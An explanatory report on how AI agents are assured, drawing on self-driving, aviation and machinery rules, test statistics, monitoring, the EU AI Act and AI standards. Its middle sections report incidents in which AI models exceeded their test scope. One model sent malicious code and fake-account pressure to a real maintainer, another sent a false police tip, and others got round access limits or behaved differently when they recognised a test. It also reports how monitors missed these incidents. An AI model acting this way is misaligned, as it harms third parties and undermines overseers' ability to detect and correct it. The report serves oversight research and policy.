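Standard braking tests cover only a small part of what a self-driving car has to deal with. The car may also meet a police officer directing traffic by hand, or a mattress on a motorway. Regulators are therefore asking manufacturers for a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and environment.

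A safety case starts with a broad claim and breaks it down into smaller ones. The manufacturer might claim that its car is safe in a certain city, and support this with claims that the car detects pedestrians at night, obeys temporary signs and stops safely when a sensor fails. Each smaller claim needs evidence, such as simulations, track tests or records from public roads. If the car later fails to notice a pedestrian in heavy rain, the manufacturer has to find out which claim was wrong and revise the argument. In-service reporting is essential because without it, the safety case would only describe what the manufacturer believed at launch.

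The UN's draft global rules on automated driving combine these methods. A manufacturer would need an audited safety management system and a safety case. Its vehicles would have to pass tests, and it would have to monitor them on the road and report safety problems to the authorities. A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which scheduled a vote for June. If adopted then, the rules would take effect in early 2027. An older rule, UN Regulation 157, covers only automated lane keeping.

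The UK's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024. It calls for safety principles under which self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company must be responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives, and the government can later suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Withholding safety information, or giving false information, can be a crime. Most of the system still depends on detailed regulations, which the government aims to have in place in the second half of 2027. The government planned to allow small pilots of driverless passenger services from spring 2026.

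A safety case can also give false confidence, so its reviewers need to look for what it leaves out. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire in flight, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious hazards, partly because the people preparing it assumed the Nimrod was already safe.

### Why aviation freezes its models

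The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its main guidance on machine learning in March 2024. It covers systems that assist people or work with them, such as software that finds a runway in camera images. It applies only to models that finish learning before use, which excludes models that keep learning in flight.

The restriction follows from how aviation authorities approve software. A developer has to show that a specific version meets its requirements, and link each requirement to the tests that verify it. If the model changed during a flight, that evidence would describe a version the aircraft was no longer running. Two aircraft of the same type could also behave differently, which would make it harder to train pilots or investigate an accident.

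A developer can still improve on a frozen model by collecting data from flights, training a new version on the ground and having it approved as a design change. EASA's guidance also calls for the developer to define the conditions in which the model should work and to monitor whether it is being used within them. A runway detector trained in clear weather may fail in snow even though its weights have not changed.

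The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first formal proposal for rules on AI in November 2025. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap treats AI that has finished learning and AI that continues to learn as different safety problems.

### Machines that may learn within limits

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, is less restrictive. It allows safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour", but only under strict conditions. An example might be a sensor system that learns to tell a worker's hand from a box and stops a robot arm when it detects the hand.

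If machine learning makes such a safety function fully or partially self-evolving, the manufacturer must involve a notified body in the assessment, even if it has followed harmonised standards. This is stricter than the AI Act's rule for a hiring agent, which lets the provider assess the agent itself.

The manufacturer's risk analysis must cover how the machine's behaviour is meant to change after it goes on sale. The manufacturer must set limits for the safety functions. Neither the machine nor its operator may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning. The machine must stay within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. It must record data on safety-related decisions and log the versions of its safety software. The manufacturer keeps the decision data for one year and the version log for five.

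The robot arm may therefore learn a faster way to stack boxes, but not to ignore its emergency stop. The regulation is less clear about a model that the manufacturer trained with machine learning and then froze, since it no longer evolves.

### What carries over to agents

| Approach | Main example | What happens before a change takes effect | Main difficulty for a general agent |
|---|---|---|---|
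| Freeze the system | Aviation guidance | The developer gets a new version approved | Memory, websites and rented models keep changing |
| Approve changes in advance | FDA change plans | The company runs tests that the FDA has already reviewed | Nobody can list all the tasks or choose one set of tests |
| Audit the update process | UN Regulation 156 | The carmaker checks whether the change affects an approval | Few measurable requirements exist to check against |
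| Require a continuing safety case | Draft UN rules on automated driving | The manufacturer checks that its argument still holds | Many failures go unnoticed, so nobody reports them |

Freezing software works only partly for AI agents. A provider can keep an agent's model version, instructions and tools unchanged and clear its memory, but it cannot stop the websites the agent visits from changing, and a frozen agent still needs security fixes. Freezing would best suit an agent that does the same narrow job every day.

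Change plans also suit narrow agents, such as one that only ranks applicants for warehouse jobs. A plan is much harder to write for a general assistant that both drafts contracts and books flights. The FDA can approve a plan for Fibresolve because the software has one job, a fixed kind of input and patients whose final diagnosis is known. No single score could show that a general assistant still works as well after a change. The provider could write separate plans for the assistant's riskiest tasks, such as making payments, but would have to leave the rest uncovered. Someone would also have to review the plans, and no authority now does this for office agents.

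Auditing the update process is the easiest approach to apply to a general agent, because the auditor doesn't need to know every task the agent might do. An audit could establish which version is running, who approved it and whether the provider can restore the previous one. It would miss changes that arise from the agent's memory unless the provider treated those as updates too.

A continuing safety case is the best fit for an agent whose failures are hard to list, since the provider has to explain why the agent is safe and revise that explanation when something goes wrong. But it depends on the provider learning about failures, and a hiring agent's mistakes are much less visible than a car crash. The provider would have to look for them, perhaps by having people review a random sample of rejections. The scope of the safety case is also harder to define for a general agent, because a self-driving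 car's safety case covers particular roads and conditions, while an office agent may have no comparable boundary.

The Machinery Regulation's idea of learning within limits may be the most useful for general agents. A provider can stop an agent from deleting backups or giving itself new permissions without predicting everything it will learn. Like the robot arm's emergency stop, these limits have to be kept where the agent cannot change them. An engineer can mark out the space in which a robot arm may move, but a boundary is much harder to draw for an agent with access to email, because the permission that lets it answer a customer also lets it send that customer someone else's address.

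## How much can testing and monitoring show about an agent that changes?

A clean test result is evidence about one version of an agent on one kind of task. Showing that a serious failure is very rare takes tens of thousands of tests, and a single update can make the results outdated. Monitoring catches some of the failures that tests miss, but in 2026 Anthropic took months to find some of its own models' harmful actions.

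### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose the online shop tests its refund agent on *n* complaints and the agent never pays the wrong person. The agent's true failure rate, *p*, could still be above zero. If the tests are independent, the chance of no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so statisticians treat 3/*n* as the 95% upper bound on *p*.

After 300 clean tests, the shop can say with 95% confidence that the agent pays the wrong person less than 1% of the time. To say with the same confidence that this happens less than once in 10,000 complaints, the shop needs about 30,000 clean tests. If the agent fails once during testing, the upper bound on its failure rate rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of tests, so the shop needs about 47,000 tests in total.

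A refund agent may need a limit as strict as one wrong payment in 10,000 complaints because its mistakes add up across all the shops that use it. At that rate, a shop with 500 complaints a week would pay the wrong person two or three times a year. If the provider sells the same agent to 1,000 shops of that size, they will together pay the wrong person about 2,600 times a year.

Agents fail more often on longer tasks because each step is another chance to fail. An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes about 99.5% of five-step tasks but only about 90% of hundred-step tasks. At 99% per step, it would complete about 37% of hundred-step tasks.

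These figures are based on the assumptions that errors are independent and that any error ruins the task. In practice, agents often notice that a tool has failed and try again, which raises their success rate. But an agent that opens the wrong customer's order at step 3 may do everything after that correctly and still refund the wrong person. A company therefore has to test whole tasks of realistic length, because scores on single steps or short tasks can make an agent look more or less reliable than it is.

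### What an update does to the evidence

When the provider replaces the agent's model, the shop wants to know whether the new version makes more mistakes. Suppose the old version failed on 1% of cases and the new one fails on 2%. The usual formula for the number of cases per version is

*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates. The 7.85 reflects two common choices: a 5% risk of a false alarm when the versions are equally good, and an 80% chance of noticing a real difference of this size. The answer is about 2,300 cases per version. Telling 0.2% from 0.1% takes about 23,500. Running both versions on the same cases, as Imvaria did under its FDA change plan, can reduce these numbers.

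With 500 complaints a week, the shop would need almost five weeks of live cases to notice that the failure rate had doubled from 1% to 2%. If the provider updates the agent weekly, four more versions will have come out by then. Cursor retrains its coding model about every five hours, but unlike a small deployer, it may have enough users to collect thousands of cases between versions.

A week without mistakes is evidence only that the current version fails on less than 0.6% of complaints. A version that paid the wrong person once in 500 cases, 20 times the one-in-10,000 limit, would still have a 37% chance of making no mistakes in a week.

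The shop could add up 60 clean weeks to reach 30,000 cases, but that total describes the average of 60 versions, and last week's version could be much worse than the average. Adding up the weeks makes sense only if the shop has a separate reason to think the updates didn't affect the behaviour in question. For example, if the payment system itself blocks refunds above €50, a new model can't change that.

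Frequent comparisons also produce false alarms. If the shop compares versions every week with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if no update changes anything. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but each comparison would then need more cases.

### When tests are not independent

A provider can get more cases by simulating complaints, and it can run thousands of them overnight. If it writes 300 complaints and has a language model reword each one 100 times, it gets 30,000 tests. But an agent that handles one version of a complaint correctly will probably handle the other 99 too, so the provider learns less than it would from 30,000 different complaints.

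Survey statisticians commonly correct for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of each group (here 100) and *ρ* measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If *ρ* is 0.2, the 30,000 tests are equivalent to about 1,440 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about one in 480 instead of one in 10,000. A provider that saw no failures can't estimate *ρ* from its results, because every result is the same.

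Memory also breaks the assumption. In Shao and colleagues' simulation, the customer service agent's safety fell only after about round 60, so someone who stopped testing at round 50 would have wrongly concluded that the agent stayed safe. To test such an agent properly, the provider would have to run many separate histories from the beginning and count each one as a single trial, which is far more expensive.

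Deliberate attacks make the average failure rate even less useful. If an agent fails on one message in 10,000, an attacker who finds that message can send it every day.

### Agents that recognise a test

In 2015 American regulators found that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. An AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone programming it to. The clues might include an invented company name, an almost empty mailbox or an opportunity to misbehave that looks too convenient.

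An agent that recognises a test can behave worse or better than it does in real use. It may be more willing to harm the people in its task if it treats them as simulated, in which case the test would overstate the danger it poses in real use. If it suspects that someone is checking its conduct, it may behave better than usual, and the test would understate that danger.

Companies can partly measure whether a model's behaviour is affected by treating a situation as a test. For its latest models, Anthropic uses an investigator, equipped with tools for reading a model's internal activity, to review transcripts of simulated situations. A judge then scores how far the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 reached the threshold on this score in 43% of transcripts,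 compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Its main criticism is that Anthropic says little about how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell how much to adjust the test results. That criticism is fair, because the 43% alone doesn't show whether the model acted better or worse in those cases.

### The UK's July incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests what advanced models can do, including whether they could help with cyberattacks. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during one of these tests, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

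In a cybersecurity test, UK AISI told models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

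During the run, Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether that belief explained the attack. Long-running agents periodically replace their history with a summary to save space. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue, while another AI system simulated the responses to its actions so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they asked the model directly about the maintainer.

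After about four additions, when asked, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in circumstances where they answered, when asked, that it would cause real harm. The result depends partly on the question's wording. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

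An assessment that relies on questions may not show how an agent will act. A hiring agent could correctly explain that it must not reject applicants because of their age, and an assessor might take this as evidence that it doesn't. In the AISI replays, however, the same model gave the right answer and then did the opposite while working on a long task.

Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. In 90% of its answers it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project, although many human programmers use such assistants. In 12% it cited the year, 2026, which was correct. The researchers found 15 kinds of invalid reason, all of which favoured continuing the attack. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for conclusions that let them finish a task. They had no access to details of the training,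 so this remains a hypothesis.

### Two scores of zero

To find out whether the incident was a one-off, Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, several times each. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its reasoning for not doing so |
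|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
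| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros support only modest claims. If all the runs were independent, 500 clean runs would put GPT-5.5's rate below 0.6%, and 300 would put Opus 5.5's below 1%. But both models faced the same 100 scenarios repeatedly, and if the repeats added no information, the bound for each would be 3%.

GPT-5.5 also held back mainly because of practical obstacles it had met or expected. It might attack more often where the obstacles are smaller, or after an update that makes it more capable. Opus 5.5 gave better reasons, but it and other recent Anthropic models raised the possibility of a test of their conduct much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests.

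By contrast, GPT-6 Astra's 32% may overstate what it would do on the real internet, because it correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated.

All of these tests involved cyberattack exercises, and the models ran without the filters that normally block such work. The tests don't show how often a refund agent would harm anyone. Anthropic's models had broken into outside systems in four similar incidents, and Anthropic judged such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything.

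Some behaviour may appear only after a company starts using a model for real work. In *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology describes Anthropic's 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview before staff could use it widely as an agent. The most worrying behaviour emerged later, during monitored internal use, because a short review could not easily reproduce long tasks on connected systems. The institute concludes that companies should rely less on tests before launch and more on gradual deployment and live monitoring.

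### What the AI Act requires after a sale

For high-risk systems such as hiring agents, the EU AI Act will make some monitoring compulsory.

Article 12 requires automatic logs that help people spot possible substantial modifications as well as risky situations. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period.

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse evidence about the system's performance for as long as it is in use. The provider must follow its written monitoring plan and check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, it must also examine how the system interacts with other AI systems. Much of the evidence will have to come from deployers. The hiring agent's provider can count how many applicants the agent rejects, but only the employer can find out whether the people hired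 do the job well.

Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the national authority as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. The latest deadlines are:

- two days for a widespread infringement, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- ten days if someone has died;
- 15 days for other serious incidents, including serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

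The provider can send an incomplete report first and add the details later. But these periods start only when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. If a hiring agent starts rejecting older applicants and nobody notices for a year, the provider has not missed the 15-day deadline.

The provider must then investigate. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later examination of the causes. This is easy with a machine that can be switched off and locked in a room. An agent with memory may alter itself with the next case it handles, so the provider should immediately stop it and copy its notes, instructions and settings. The American guidance on agent incidents also advises organisations to preserve evidence. If the provider rents the model, it can record the version but can't keep a copy of the weights.

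### What a drift monitor can track

The Act doesn't specify which signals a provider should watch. For an agent like the refund agent, a company could track several, each of which would miss some problems:

| Signal | What a change might mean | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims the agent approves | The agent has become more generous, or a batch of kettles is faulty | Wrong approvals that cancel out wrong refusals |
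| Number of tool calls per case | A new model plans differently, or the agent is stuck in a loop | A short sequence of steps that does the wrong thing |
| Actions that other software blocks | The agent is pushing against its limits, or a website has changed | Harmful actions within its permissions |
| Decisions that staff reverse | The agent's judgement is getting worse | Mistakes that staff don't notice |
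| New websites or email addresses | The agent is doing something outside its usual job | Misuse of an address it normally contacts |
| Results on a fixed set of old cases | The agent itself has changed | Situations that aren't in the set |

The fixed set of old cases is especially useful because it separates changes in the agent from changes in its surroundings. If the agent approves more live claims but still decides the old cases the same way, the customers or products have probably changed.

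Monitoring can take weeks to detect a small shift in an agent's behavior. Suppose an agent handles 500 refund claims a week and normally approves 60% of them. Chance alone will typically move this rate by about two percentage points, and a common rule raises an alarm when the rate moves three times that far, to below about 53% or above about 67%. If the agent's memory pushes its true approval rate to 64%, it will pay about 20 extra refunds a week. The alarm would have roughly a 12% chance of going off each week, so on average the shift would go undetected for almost nine weeks, and the agent would pay about 170 unjustified refunds in that time. Methods that add up small deviations from week to week usually detect a shift of this size sooner.

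Rare mistakes may not change any of these numbers. If five of the week's 500 decisions are wrong and an employee checks 50 at random, the sample has about a 40% chance of including at least one of the five.

### What Anthropic's monitoring missed

These problems also arise at Anthropic, which has far more data and expertise than a shop. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which Anthropic published on 9 October, describes four kinds of unintended action. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world effects and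 were much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

In one case, Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and sent a message through the tip form, claiming to have seen "someone matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

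Most of the signals in the table above would not have revealed this tip. Visiting unfamiliar websites was the model's job, a single form would not have changed any average, and no software blocked the action. The model had also not clearly broken its instructions. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic had told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. A rule requiring a person or another program to check every form before it was sent would probably have caught the tip.

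The case also weakens Anthropic's reassurance about ordinary use, at least for minor harm, because nobody had asked this model to attack anything.

Searches of old records can miss incidents. Before first reporting the break-ins in July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search overlooked a set of transcripts from tests in which Claude also had access. In August the company found a fourth break-in, from January, in that set. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

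The company had the evidence of the January break-in for about seven months but didn't know where to look. A provider that kept its logs for only the six months the AI Act requires might have deleted that evidence before anyone searched for it.

Monitors that read a model's reasoning can also fail when that reasoning is mistaken. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of the earlier break-ins, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. AISI instead discovered its incident through network traffic, which looked unusual regardless of what the model believed about its targets.

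Monitoring an agent's actions also makes it possible to intervene in time. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic describes a classifier that monitors for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier might not have stopped the police tip, because that model was supposed to have internet access.

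Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the summer's incidents at several organisations had different causes, but that "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored". The police tip suggests that monitoring also has to cover the specific kind of harm involved. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. A shop that cut off its refund agent's access in the same way would have to go back to paying refunds by hand.

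## Who writes the standards, and what is a certificate worth?

An employer that buys a hiring agent can't run tens of thousands of tests on it or read the provider's logs, so it has to rely on other evidence, such as an auditor's certificate or the provider's claim that it followed a harmonised standard. How much that evidence is worth depends on who wrote the standard, who checked the provider and who paid for the check.

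### The committee behind the European standards

In JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, working groups of individual experts draft the standards and try to reach consensus. National standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France, then vote on the drafts, after settling their positions in mirror committees at home. According to *Status and Future Prospects of the Standardization Framework Industry 4.0* (2025), CEN and CENELEC weight these votes by population, which makes the German bodies among the most powerful. Four EU-funded organisations that represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment can join the discussions but can't vote.

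Nobody publishes a list of the committee's members. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 people whom online sources linked to the committee. Of these, 78 (55%) worked for companies or consultancies, 23 (16%) for universities or think tanks and 13 (9%) for civil society. The European Commission cites a 2025 internal survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

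Neither figure is reliable. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts the committee at 300 or more experts, and the campaigners found fewer than half of them. Consultants may have been easier to find because they have a business reason to advertise their membership online. The survey results are on a members-only platform, and the "independents" may include consultants. Shortly before the survey, the Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry still made up the majority.

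The number of seats also matters less than who writes the drafts. An officer on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the drafts and at most five write them. A company with offices in several countries can join several national committees. One expert said that people from seven countries who expressed very similar opinions turned out to "have the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, although heads of delegation must present the position agreed by their national committee. Two of the 89 members of the British mirror committee came from civil society.

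Companies do not always get the standards they want. Another expert told the campaigners that large American companies pushed hard to use ISO/IEC 42001 as the European standard for quality management. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year, but the Commission judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable, and the committee wrote EN 18286 instead. The committee also needs companies' knowledge, because without people who build AI systems it could easily write tests that nobody can run.

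### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and open the committee's minutes and working documents to the public.

The European Commission replied in February 2026 that the rules for its own expert groups would not suit a standards committee. Those rules require experts to have no conflict of interest, which would exclude the AI providers whose expertise the committee needs. This is a good reason not to ban conflicts of interest, but a weak reason not to require disclosure, since a consultant could name its clients and keep its seat. The Commission said only that someone would have to assess how disclosure would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model.

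The Commission said that seven of its officials were registered as non-voting observers on JTC 21. It also said that about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found several problems, including with the level of technical detail.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, according to the decision summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026). The Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, Anjinho found, and it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. Anjinho also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and suggested ways to do so.

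The decision is about the Commission's conduct, because the Ombudsman has no power over CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations. It does not require them to name any experts, so a job applicant still cannot find out whose employees wrote the draft on bias.

### Do providers set their own standards?

In June 2026 the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone argued in Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* that AI providers increasingly set the standards by which others judge them. Until a standard specifies how much accuracy or human oversight is enough, the provider has to choose and write down its own limit. If someone later complains, a court may have no other detailed account of what compliance means, so it may start from the provider's.

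For example, suppose the hiring company allows its agent to change its decision on up to 3% of applicants when only their names change. If other providers copy this limit and a court accepts it, 3% could become the norm without any public body having chosen it.

Cofone finds the same pattern in American employment law, where the federal guidelines for checking whether a hiring test discriminates date from 1978 and were written for paper tests. He also cites the Dutch tax authority, which used a risk-scoring algorithm and wrongly accused about 26,000 families of benefit fraud. He thinks a published limit on errors could have forced an earlier correction. This case supports him less well, because a limit would have helped only if someone had been measuring the errors.

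He blames underfunded standards bodies, companies that prefer loose requirements, and the different vocabularies of lawyers and engineers. He wants lawyers and technical staff to draft rules together and research funders to support frameworks both groups can use, but accepts that neither change would be enough alone.

One reply is that regulators often lack the knowledge to write the limits themselves. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, call this a "technical deficit". They also see a "democratic deficit" when private companies make value judgments that the public should make. They propose that governments set the required outcomes and license private regulators, and that AI companies be required to buy regulation from one of them. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which such a system would regulate.

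The European Commission replies that it still controls the result. It can refuse to list a standard, and a member state or the European Parliament can object to one that it has listed. But the Commission also says it may not interfere in a standard's technical content if the standard meets the legal requirements. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the Commission can write its own binding specifications only if the standards process fails. Some academics want the Commission to preside over the drafting, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. Hennessy, however, warns in *European standardization in flux* that EU interference might damage the legitimacy of European standards.

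The Commission's review answers Cofone's objection only where there is a standard to review. Since he wrote, the Commission has listed a standard on quality management, but none on accuracy or bias. On accuracy and bias, the hiring agent's provider will be judged largely against its own file, which no official has to read before the agent goes on sale.

### Speed or consensus

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to let a small group finish delayed drafts and to let some standards skip the final vote. The decision caused a separate dispute.

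The case for speed is that without standards, providers have to guess what the law requires, and this is hardest for small companies with few lawyers. CEN-CENELEC stressed that the small group would consist of experts already active on the committee, that the working groups would see each draft before the enquiry, and that the enquiry would stay open to everyone.

CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025) reports that several committee members warned of serious unintended consequences. The drafts cover trustworthiness, datasets and bias, where people disagree about values as well as engineering. A small group can agree on a formula quickly, but it has less authority to decide how much unequal treatment is acceptable.

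The shortcut also weakens the public enquiry, because comments on a standard that skips the final vote can't be addressed until the next edition. If a trade union found a flaw in the draft standard on bias, then for years companies could still gain a presumption of conformity by following the flawed version.

The argument for moving quickly was stronger before legislators postponed the high-risk rules. Providers still need the standards well before the new date, but the delay leaves more time for a vote.

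### Paying to read the rules

Standards bodies usually sell their standards. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that the income helps pay for organising the committees and checking the quality of their work. The objection is that harmonised standards have legal effects, and people should not have to pay to read the law.

The EU's Court of Justice largely accepted this objection in March 2024. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and the Irish group Right to Know, had asked the Commission for copies of four standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, citing copyright. The court ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that an overriding public interest justified disclosing them. It did not abolish copyright in standards or order standards bodies to stop selling them.

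The European Commission reads the ruling as covering a standard only once the Official Journal has listed it. On that reading, people can request EN 18286 but not the unfinished drafts on accuracy or bias. The Commission also says it must withhold minutes and experts' contributions to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. European Ombudsman Anjinho pointed out in a letter to the Commission, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the court had not decided whether the public interest also extends to minutes and lists of participants.

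### What certificates have shown elsewhere

Even a good standard does little if nobody checks the actual product. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants with a CE marking, and the German notified body TÜV Rheinland assessed PIP's quality system. PIP's file described an approved medical silicone, but the company filled many of its implants with a cheaper industrial one.

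TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined the company's business records or had an implant tested. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after reports that the implants ruptured unusually often. By then about 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. A French court later sentenced the company's founder to four years in prison.

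In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or check business records, though it had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. French appeal judges nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. EU law now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits to medical device makers at least once every five years.

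An agent's provider could mislead an auditor in the same way, by presenting a careful version and selling another. It could also do so by accident, by updating the model after the audit. An auditor would learn more by choosing a customer without warning and testing the agent that customer uses.

PIP is a single case of fraud, so it does not show how well certificates usually work. The wider evidence is mixed:

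- **Workplace safety.** Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?*, studied American workplaces certified to OHSAS 18001, a management-system standard. Safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification, and certification itself reduced injuries and illnesses by about 20%.
- **Website privacy.** Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, found that websites with a seal from the company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. The scheme was easy to join, and dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal.
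- **Factory pollution.** Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor. When the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings, the auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less.

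The first result gives some support to management-system certificates such as those for ISO/IEC 42001, though an injury at work is much easier to notice than an unfair rejection. The Gujarat experiment suggests that it matters a great deal who pays the auditor. There appears to be no comparable study of whether certified AI companies have fewer incidents.

### Private certificates for agents

Some companies now offer certificates for agents themselves. The best-known standard of this kind is AIUC-1, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up that launched publicly in July 2025. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society.

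An independent auditor checks the company's policies and technical controls. Testers also try to make the agent leak data, follow malicious instructions, invent facts or misuse its tools. The certificate lasts a year, but the company must repeat the technical tests at least every three months to keep it. AIUC also updates the standard every quarter, which helps it keep up with new attacks but means that certificates from different years may not be comparable.

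The refund shop learns more from a certificate of this kind than from one for ISO/IEC 42001, because someone has tried to break the agent. But if the provider updates the agent weekly, about 12 new versions will come out between quarterly tests. Even 5,000 independent tests without a failure would only show that the agent fails on less than 0.06% of similar cases. The shop's own tools and settings may also differ from those in the tests.

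The company seeking the certificate pays for it, as PIP did. AIUC addresses this conflict of interest by linking certification to insurance that covers losses caused by the agent. If the tests are too lenient, the insurer may have to pay for the resulting mistakes. This approach has good precedents in the United States, where insurers helped fund Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in the 1890s, and they now fund car crash tests through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety.

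Companies also have more reason to want such insurance. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude claims involving generative AI from general liability policies.

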